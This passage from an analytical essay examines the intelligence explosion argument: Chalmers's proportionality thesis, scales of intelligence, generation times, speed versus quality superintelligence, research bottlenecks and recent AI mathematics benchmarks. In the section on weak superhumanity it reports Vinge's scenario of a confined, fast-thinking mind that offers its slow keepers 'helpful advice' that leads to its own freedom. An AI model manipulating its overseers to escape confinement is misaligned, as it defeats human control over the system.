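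Speed plays a small role in Good's argument. He based his estimate of the machine's cost on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, then added that the machine might cost less because he expected electronic components to be a million times faster than neurons. He did not say that faster machines would finish each new design sooner, which is the step Yudkowsky's series of doublings depends on.

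### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers needed a premise about the size of the improvements to get from a series of better machines to an explosion. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design.

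If the thesis is true and the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, then each generation can improve on the last by at least 10 per cent. At that rate, intelligence doubles within eight generations and passes a hundred times the human level in the forty-ninth. Chalmers used a hundredfold increase as an example of what might count as superintelligence, and he pointed out that the thesis only has to hold until machines reach that level.

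It might also fail well before that. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214, so no machine in the series will be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started it.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, points out that the total of diminishing gains does not always level off. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … get smaller, but their sum has no limit. The table applies this pattern to gains in intelligence and compares it with Chalmers's two cases. Human designers have a score of 1.

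| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

How quickly returns diminish matters more than whether they do. The last column has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to reach 2 and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to reach 100, so the lack of a limit would make no practical difference. Growth that does level off can go a very long way first. Starting from a gain of 10 per cent, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times the human level if each gain is 90 per cent as large as the one before, and at about 17,000 times if each is 99 per cent as large.

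Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he still found the thesis plausible. He argued that a gain of 10 per cent would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, so the next gain could be considerably larger than 10 per cent. As evidence, he said that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

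The example shows that a small difference in ability can decide whether someone makes a discovery at all. It gives little evidence about whether gains persist from one generation of designers to the next, because each generation starts after its predecessors have made the discoveries they were capable of.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Responding later to his commentators, Chalmers said that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each machine to exceed its designer by at least a fixed amount. He accepted that this leaves open whether machines can always create such a successor. He did not expect that any single method could be extended forever, but he thought more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. He was disappointed that none of the commentators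 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it.

In the same response, Chalmers reported a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggested two weak points. It isn't clear that we can teach a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, partly because the human brain has a limited capacity. AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the mind they are working on, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument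 is not enough to establish its conclusion.

### Intelligence on different scales

These percentages make sense only if there is a scale on which one machine can be 10 per cent more intelligent than another. IQ is not such a scale. A person with an IQ of 110 scores higher than about three-quarters of the population, but that doesn't make them 10 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

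Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument succeeds on one scale, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose that human designers score 100 and that every generation gains 10 per cent. On a second scale, which takes the base-10 logarithm of each score, the human designers score 2 and each generation adds about 0.041, so the gain falls from about 2 per cent in the first generation to about 1 per cent by the fiftieth. A machine that is a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers on the first scale is only twice as intelligent on the second. The proportionality thesis therefore holds only on the first scale, although the machines are the same.

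Both kinds of scale are in use. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which means their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

Changing to a logarithmic scale does not affect whether a quantity grows without limit. The first case in the table is therefore unlimited on both scales, and the second levels off on both. But some scales have a maximum. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its mistakes can grow without limit, but the percentage of answers it gets right cannot exceed 100.

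Chalmers responded by restricting the argument to scales that match people's intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough that a very high score means intelligence far beyond human level. This gives the conclusion meaning, but those judgements are probably too vague to distinguish a 10 per cent gain from a 5 per cent gain.

Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that does not depend on intelligence. It requires only a capacity that makes a system better at creating other systems with the same capacity, and he suggested programming ability as a candidate. Programming ability is easier to test than intelligence in general, but an explosion in it would matter only if other abilities increased along with it. He thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

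### How long each generation takes

Good's reasoning and the proportionality thesis both describe a sequence of machines, but neither includes how long each machine takes to design, so the forty-nine generations needed for a hundredfold increase could take weeks or centuries.

| Time to design and build each generation | Time for 49 generations |
| --- | --- |
| 20 years | 980 years |
| 2 years | 98 years |
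| 1 month | about 4 years |
| 1 day | 7 weeks |

Ord calls this interval the generation time, and he thinks people who study intelligence explosions have neglected it. It varies with the kind of improvement. He suggests it could take decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to design a better way of training a model, and seconds to redesign the software around a model.

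If every generation of machines takes the same time to design, intelligence stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Suppose each machine exceeds its designer by the square of the designer's intelligence. Starting from 1, the series goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The continuous version of this rule, dx/dt = x², reaches infinity in a finite time. But if each generation takes a year, only a finite number of machines will exist by any date, each with finite intelligence. Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation times shrink quickly enough for their sum to converge. If they do, intelligence reaches infinity even when each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

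Vinge expected the generations to get shorter because greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he applied this reasoning to any source of superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, close connections between people and computers, and improvements to human biology.

Vinge supported the claim with an analogy from evolution. Animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection can work, whereas people can imagine the consequences of an action without carrying it out, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. The analogy makes one large acceleration plausible, when thinking machines take over from people, but it does not show that each later generation of machines will arrive faster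 than the last, especially if, as Hanson suggested to Yudkowsky, the task becomes harder at every step. Vinge was also relying on faster hardware for the higher speeds.

Chalmers was more explicit about the timing. He claimed that superintelligence would follow "soon after" the first machines more intelligent than any human, by which he meant within decades. To support this, he added the premise that these machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Good's reasoning and the proportionality thesis do not provide that premise.

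He also described the two explosions happening together. If every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, the first generation takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and all 49 generations take just under four. Without the increase in speed, they would take 98 years.

### What the argument assumes

For smarter designers to produce an intelligence explosion, all of the following have to be true.

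1. There is a scale of intelligence, or of some narrower capacity such as programming ability, on which it makes sense to compare machines, and a very high score on it brings abilities that people care about.
2. People are capable of building the first machine that is more intelligent than they are.
3. More intelligent machines are better at designing machines, and better than whole organizations of engineers as well as individual ones.
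4. The gains from one generation to the next do not shrink too quickly. If the first gain is 10 per cent, each later gain has to be about 98 per cent as large as the one before it for intelligence to reach a hundred times the human level.
5. Any upper limit on intelligence is far above the human level.
6. The machines use their ability to design successors, and have the energy and money to do so. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle. People might decide to prevent the process, and intelligent machines might conclude that creating successors was not in their interests.
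7. For the explosion to happen within years or decades, each generation must also take a short time to design and build.

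## Whether thinking faster amounts to thinking better

Faster hardware could shorten the time each generation of machines takes to design the next, but Chalmers did not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. He assumed that the two are conceptually independent. This assumption separates the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion by definition, but it leaves open how many more problems a mind could solve if it had a thousand times longer to work on them.

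### The dog mind

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while discussing whether people could safely confine a superintelligent machine. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of his essay, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being confined at home with limited access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He called this kind of fast thinking weak superhumanity, so he believed that speed alone could make a mind impossible to contain.

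Vinge thought that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different from a sped-up human mind, although he found it hard to say how. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. With a millionfold speed-up, those years would pass in about nine hours, and the dog would presumably have gained a lot of experience but no human insight.

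The example is persuasive because more time would not seem to help a dog do geometry. Hutter (2012) similarly argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without simply being faster. But it is less clear what the example implies about a human mind. People have spent thousands of years extending what they can think about, with writing, algebra and other tools, so a person with a thousand years to think might move beyond the level they started at.

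Vinge added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up. A dog cannot rewire its own mind, however fast it thinks. AIs as capable as human researchers might be able to improve their own design, and if they could, running them faster would bring the improvement sooner.

Some people might reply that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses a version of this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. If so, later minds could be faster than ours but could not understand anything that we could never understand. Yudkowsky suggested that the idea was inspired by the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory.

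He objected that simulating a mind is different from understanding what it understands. Someone who cannot learn linear algebra could in principle simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, if they were immortal and never got bored, but they still would not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could also pass this test of generality.

The simulation would still produce von Neumann's answers, so with enough time, even a mind badly suited to a problem could get the results of a better one. Yudkowsky's figures for neurons, synapses and firing rates imply about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second in one brain, so a person who worked through one event per second would need about 300 million years to simulate a single second of von Neumann's thought. Speed can therefore replace a better design in principle, but the speed needed may be far beyond what faster chips could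 provide.

### Speeding up the mind, its surroundings, or both

Hutter analysed what happens when faster computers speed up an agent, its environment, or both. He imagined a simulated world whose inhabitants are programs. If the whole simulation speeds up uniformly, the inhabitants cannot tell, because their thoughts speed up as much as their surroundings. If they can observe the real world, they will see it slow down, and the people outside will seem slower but no less intelligent.

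If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision. Hutter compared this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering quickly. The agent's decisions should improve until it receives more information than it can process. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation. Its decisions should also improve, but there may be a limit to what it can work out from the same evidence.

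As an example, suppose that a doctor receives one laboratory result an hour and spends the hour thinking about it.

| What runs ten times faster | Results per calendar hour | Doctor's subjective time per result | Effect on the diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 hour | None |
| The doctor | 1 | 10 hours | Better reasoned, from the same evidence |
| The laboratory | 10 | 6 minutes | Better informed, but less reasoned |
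| Both | 10 | 1 hour | The same diagnosis, ten times sooner |

An AI that designs chips and runs on faster hardware could be in either the second or the fourth situation. If it has to wait for a factory to send back a test chip, it can do more thinking in the meantime and may produce a better design. If its experiments are simulations running on the same new hardware, the results also arrive faster, and it reaches the same design sooner.

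Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. In the extreme case, the inhabitants of the simulated world notice nothing, while observers outside see activity that is too fast to follow and eventually looks like noise. But an intelligence explosion may still have happened even if nobody can observe it. Even if the inhabitants can't notice a uniform speed-up, people outside might still receive a century's worth of inventions in a year.

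### Where more time produces better answers

Hutter accepted that speed and intelligence can be related. He pointed out that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which produce better results when given more computation. A chess program that can examine more positions before moving will often find a better move. The improvement will look like greater skill to an opponent who doesn't know what hardware the program is running on.

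The benefit of thinking faster depends on the problem. Hutter noted that for some well-defined tasks, usually search and planning, there are algorithms that converge on the best possible answer as computing power grows without limit. In more realistic and complex situations, which usually require learning, many algorithms stop improving short of the best answer.

Hutter also asked whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same output for the same input but runs faster. If it is not, then making an AI system more efficient does not make it more intelligent either. It is reasonable to call the two programs equally intelligent when there is no deadline. But under a deadline, the faster program has spare computing time, which an anytime algorithm could use to improve the answer. Hutter therefore thought that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence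 was not trivial.

Yudkowsky observed that twenty-first-century technology would look like magic to people of the eleventh century, though their brains were much like ours. He allowed that genetic change might have played some part, but thought time was the far more obvious explanation for the difference. Time gives events the opportunity to happen one after another, which he called "serial causal depth". Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine.

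Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about a hundred consecutive steps, even if billions of neurons take part. Yudkowsky estimates that people talking continuously for 150,000 years, with one utterance every five seconds, would have produced about 10¹² utterances in sequence. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ consecutive operations in a day. The comparison illustrates how many more consecutive steps computers can take, but it does not establish that a day of computing equals 150,000 years of conversation, because an utterance involves far more processing than a single operation.

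If a community of minds could live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, it might advance as far as people did between the eleventh century and today. An outsider could find this hard to distinguish from a leap in intelligence. But those human advances also required experiments, instruments and a growing population. Yudkowsky acknowledged that thinking twice as fast would do little to help astronomers, who would still have to wait for telescopes. In theoretical mathematics, by contrast, thinking speed is almost the only limit on progress.

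By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer thought faster hardware was likely to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. Clock speeds had stalled, and he expected an AI to spread across existing computers instead of waiting for new chips. He still expected AI to think very fast at some stage, because an AI designed by humans would probably take far more consecutive steps than necessary. Better algorithms could speed up its thinking by removing many of those steps.

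### One large mind or many small ones

In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, Solomonoff argued that extra computing power achieves much more in one machine than divided among many. He wrote that it was better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room. Two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, or far more if they communicate very well. Like Good, he thought speech limits how closely people can cooperate, because it gives them poor access to each other's non-verbal ideas. The parts of a large machine could share everything in detail, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science.

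He didn't give a formula, but his numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. He had equated the computer science community with ten thousand machines of human capacity. He now suspected that a single machine could do the same work with at least 3 to 10 times less total capacity, or about 1,000 to 3,300 times that of one human. If scientific output rises as a power of capacity, these figures imply an exponent between about 1.14 and 1.33, so a machine with twice the capacity does 2.2 to 2.5 times as much science. Solomonoff thought the true reduction was probably larger, but he offered no measurements.

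Yudkowsky described a 1999 chess game that offers some support. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team coordinated by four young chess stars. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. On Yudkowsky's rough count, one brain with 10¹⁴ synapses had beaten a group with 10¹⁸. But most of the voters had little chess skill to contribute. Yudkowsky also learned later that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, and agreed that this weakened the evidence substantially.

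Solomonoff's argument concerns capacity, which could come from a faster processor or from more processors working closely together. The argument applies easily to speed, because a researcher who thinks ten times as fast remembers all of their earlier work, while ten researchers have to explain their ideas to each other.

Hutter was more cautious about adding minds. He thought a larger society could make more inventions per year, and that a society might be more intelligent than any of its members, as an ant colony seems to be. But he saw no clear relationship between the number of individuals making a decision and how intelligent the result is.

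The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these possibilities separate names in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one chapter for an online reading group.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, so it is especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts. People can improve it by adding minds or by organizing them better.
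- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, as humans can do work that is beyond other animals.

The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, which cites the book, adds that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, so a brilliant machine that took a century to answer a question would not qualify.

Bostrom thought that the three forms are directly good at different tasks, but can indirectly achieve the same things because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast mind of human quality could do the research needed to build a better kind of mind, which Vinge's dog could not. This requires that minds of human quality can discover how to build better ones, which is also a premise of the intelligence argument, and speed would then determine when they succeeded.

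### Chess ratings and computing power

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to estimate how much extra computing power improves ability. In a 2018 series on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. The ratings rose in almost a straight line, although computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten wrote that computing power doubled every eighteen months. At that rate, it doubles twenty times in thirty years, which is about a millionfold increase.

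Felten applied this pattern to Good's argument. If exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produces only linear growth in its ability to design other machines, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k log I

A machine whose intelligence rose from a thousand to a million on this scale would improve only twice as fast as before. Its intelligence would grow roughly like t log t, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but said nobody could know for sure.

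The result depends on the scale. Ord's point about Elo ratings implies that the same straight line looks exponential when measured in odds. A lead of 100 points gives odds of nearly 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 points gives more than 300 to 1. It isn't obvious which scale better describes the ability to design machines.

The graph also reflects both faster computers and better programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Chess is a favourable case for speed because the rules are fixed and a program can examine future positions without waiting for the outside world. Even in chess, by Felten's measure, enormous increases in computing power produced only steady gains in rating.

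### Longer reasoning against better models

Current AI systems make it possible to test the value of thinking time more directly, because a user can pay for the same model to reason longer. A model given ten times as long to work on a problem is in roughly the same position as one that runs ten times as fast with the original deadline.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides some of the clearest recent evidence. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, tested five models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5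 solved none.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, the technical account (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), reports that Astra costs about twice as much per token (a short piece of text) as GPT-5.6 Sol. With equal spending, Astra could therefore produce only about half as much reasoning text, yet it solved more problems.

Astra also solved one more problem when a pricing mistake gave it a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at the older model's rates, and the attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit really cost $545 to $572. The additional problem cost $405 to solve, and they left it out of Astra's official score.

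They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different setups, and raised its total to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
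| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so longer reasoning probably helped. Repetition helped too, since most attempts at problems 548 and 571 failed. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any.

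These results suggest that longer reasoning can partly make up for using a weaker model, but they don't show how much. Epoch AI reported larger budgets only for Astra, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved the same two problems with ten or a hundred times as much money. The need for a Lean proof also complicates the comparison. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find the right idea and still run out of money before completing a proof that a computer could check.

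Older models may also be able to do more than such scores suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had each reproduced one of Astra's ten results, a proof that certain algebraic objects called nonsofic groups exist. He thinks that getting a particular result often requires only asking the right question and letting the model work on it. But people chose this problem for the older models after Astra had solved it. A researcher looking for something new would not know in advance which problems deserved the time.

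An older test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, showed the effect of trying again. GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 very difficult problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight across both runs, so doubling the number of attempts raised the total by a third.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI developers had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. So at least some of the problems Astra had failed to solve were solvable, but the total does not show how much of the progress was due to better models, more computing or human help.

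### Both explosions at once

In Chalmers's combined explosion, each generation takes two subjective years of work and is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The table shows this over ten generations, starting from machines of speed 1 and intelligence 1.

| Generation produced | Calendar time to produce it | Total time elapsed | Speed | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
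| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 3.9 years | 32 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 34 hours | just under 4 years | 1,024 | 2.59 |

Without the increase in speed, the same ten generations would take 20 years and reach the same intelligence. In this example, speed changes only how soon the machines reach that intelligence, which comes from the 10 per cent gains. If the machines stopped becoming more intelligent after the fifth generation, the schedule would not change, because Chalmers kept the work for each generation at two subjective years.

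It might be more realistic to assume that smarter machines design their successors faster. Suppose a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent needs only 1/1.1 times as long. If hardware speed stays constant, the first generation takes two years, the next takes about 1.82, and the total for infinitely many generations is 22 years. Better thinking alone would then be enough to reach infinity in a finite time, although much later than with speed doublings. If both effects operated together, this would take about 3.7 years, only slightly less than the four years from speed alone.

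Speed can make a large difference even without the infinity. Suppose the machines stopped getting faster after the fifth generation, at 32 times their original speed, and each generation still took two subjective years. Every later generation would take about 23 days. The tenth would arrive after 4.2 years, and the forty-ninth after about 6.6 years instead of the 98 it would take at the original speed. If the gains of 10 per cent continued that long, the forty-ninth would have more than a hundred times the original intelligence.

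## Whether research speeds up as much as its researchers do

Chalmers's combined explosion and Yudkowsky's series of doublings both assume that machines that think twice as fast finish each round of research in half the time. This is true only if a round consists entirely of thinking and every round takes the same amount of thinking. Solomonoff similarly had to assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Robin Hanson questioned these assumptions in the 1990s, and economists have since made measurements that address some of his questions.

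### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky presented recursive Moore's law to the Extropians in November 1996. Hanson replied that computer power is not smartness, and he asked for a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

William Kitchen thought Yudkowsky could answer the first objection, because the computers in his scenario already match human intelligence. But Kitchen saw no natural law behind the two-year figure, even in calendar time, and expected progress to keep coming in lulls and bursts.

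Hanson developed the second objection in September 1998, during the debate between Finney and colleagues. He wasn't sure whose computing power Yudkowsky meant, so he considered two possibilities. If progress in hardware depends on the thinking of all humanity, it should have sped up as the population grew. But the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in doubling times, and for most of history it grew without any improvement in computers. If progress depends only on hardware researchers, doubling their number should halve the doubling time. Hanson did not expect this, nor did he think that a large number of computer researchers could have achieved much in 1700. He believed that over the previous half-century doubling times had not shortened as fast as the number of hardware researchers had grown, and he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky replied that the series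 was an illustration and gave no figures.

These examples count against Solomonoff more than against Yudkowsky, because they concern growing numbers of researchers, while Yudkowsky's series of doublings has a fixed number of researchers who get faster. Hanson had addressed speed earlier that month, in an exchange with Hal Finney about Vinge. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors producing it do, and he offered two counterexamples. Growth had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster without much effect on growth.

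Finney answered that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made a noticeable difference. Once they supplied nearly all of the world's brainpower, the ability to solve problems might increase along with total computing power. Hanson replied that even then this ability would double perhaps once every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But he was assuming that computing power would keep growing at its existing rate, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Solomonoff rejected.

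Finney also imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson thought there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long limited growth.

### Using computers and running on them

Kitchen and Damien Sullivan had both pointed out that engineers already design computers with the help of computers. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed judging how much this matters by imagining that the engineers had different computers and asking how much the rate of progress would change. He supposed that Intel's engineers had to work with machines from 1998, or that they received machines from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the technology but not copy it. He guessed that this would make very little difference, with chips taking perhaps nineteen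 months to double in the first case and seventeen in the second, instead of eighteen. Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers, so he doubted that a shortage of computing power was holding back its research.

One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, for a small part of its income. He did not work at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected, so his figures are guesses. If they are roughly right, existing design tools provide too little feedback to cause an explosion, and we can learn little from them about engineers who are themselves programs.

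Yudkowsky compared the existing feedback to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest. His income rises once and then stays level, whereas an investor who keeps reinvesting the interest gets exponential growth. To get strong feedback in chip design, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers, along with the rest of the economy, ran on the chips they made. If they then received chips from six doublings in the future, everything they did would happen 64 times as fast by the calendar. Let y be the subjective time that has passed, and suppose that computing speed is e^y. Then:

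dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the date when y becomes infinite. Computing speed is therefore 1/(C − t), the same curve as in the continuous version of Yudkowsky's earlier series.

He used this model to consider a stall in Moore's law, with no improvement from 2020 until a breakthrough ten years later. If the engineers had moved onto their own chips in 2008 and speeds doubled every eighteen subjective months, they would have completed eight doublings by 2020 on their own calendar. They would then be thinking 256 times as fast as people, so the ten-year stall would last about two weeks in the outside world.

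Hanson objected in the comments that factors can reinforce each other in a loop without making growth accelerate. He also thought the model extremely stark because it left out items that even the simplest economic growth models usually include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop does not always cause an explosion. In his model, the outcome depends on how speed increases with subjective time. If speed increases linearly, dy/dt = y and growth is exponential. If it increases with the square of subjective time, dy/dt = y² and growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If speed stops increasing, growth stops accelerating.

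Yudkowsky did not consider the scenario realistic. He assumed that the engineers' robots and sensors improved as quickly as their chips, so the engineers never had to wait for the outside world.

### Work that does not speed up

Suppose instead that a share f of the first two-year round goes on things that the researchers cannot speed up by thinking faster, such as building a factory, processing test chips or waiting for an experiment to finish. The rest of the round is thinking, which takes half as long each time. In years, the rounds last:

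2, then 2f + (1 − f), then 2f + (1 − f)/2, then 2f + (1 − f)/4, and so on

The thinking takes at most 4(1 − f) years in total, however many rounds there are. But the delays add 2f years to every round, so the total time has no limit and the infinity point disappears. As the thinking time in each round shrinks towards zero, the doubling time approaches 2f years.

If f is 0.1, the first four rounds take two years, 13 months, 8 months and 5 months, and later rounds approach 2.4 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach 10 doublings, which make the researchers about a thousand times as fast, and 20 doublings, which make them about a million times as fast.

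| Share that cannot speed up (f) | Eventual doubling time | Time to a thousandfold | Time to a millionfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none; infinity after 4 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.01 | 1 week | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 2.4 months | 5.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 12 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |

A doubling every 2.4 months multiplies speed by 32 each year. That would be an explosion in Good's sense, far faster than anything in the history of science, but it would be ordinary exponential growth. Once the researchers were a million times as fast as people, they would think for about a minute in each round and then wait 2.4 months, which would feel to them like more than 200,000 years.

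In 2013, Yudkowsky compared delays of this kind to those in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When uranium atoms split, they release most neutrons at once, but about 0.6 per cent emerge later. The reaction could not sustain itself without these late neutrons, so its output doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor in each round of splitting, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought that the time it takes to build better sensors and tools might slow a self-improving AI in the same way.

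How large f is depends on the kind of research. Yudkowsky noticed that most laboratories close at night so that the staff can sleep, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. He inferred that researchers, not equipment, limit most fields. This is reasonable for people who think at human speed, but a laboratory that uses its equipment eight hours a day can at most triple that use, so researchers who worked more than three times as fast would have to wait for it.

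He also expected investors to fund faster equipment if equipment became the bottleneck. There has been little reason to build instruments for faster researchers, because nobody can currently speed up a researcher's brain. Faster equipment could bring back the infinity point if the delays kept shrinking by a steady percentage, but not if they reached a minimum. For example, if f is 0.1 and the delays get 10 per cent shorter in every round, they add up to two years and the whole series takes 5.6 years.

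A minimum seems more realistic for anything involving growing crystals or moving concrete. Yudkowsky thought that a fast enough mind might avoid much of the waiting by extracting more from existing data and planning the shortest route to better tools. He acknowledged that building better tools would still take longer than writing better programs.

### When each doubling is harder than the last

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provided the figures that Hanson asked for in 1998. They treated economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity fell sharply. In one example, Moore's law, doubling chip density at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers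 as in the early 1970s.

This is hard to reconcile with Solomonoff's second equation, in which progress in hardware is proportional to the size of the research community. Eighteen times as many researchers should have reduced his halving time from four years to less than three months. Solomonoff counted all computer scientists and measured the price of computing instead of the density of chips, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

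A small change to his equation allows for ideas that become harder to find. The calculations below are a worked extension of the model and do not come from Solomonoff or from Bloom and colleagues. The new equation is:

d(ln x)/dt = A·c·x^(−β)

As before, c is the size of the research community and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The exponent β measures how quickly the research gets harder. Each doubling of x takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so β = 0 gives Solomonoff's original equation and β = 1 means that each doubling takes twice as much.

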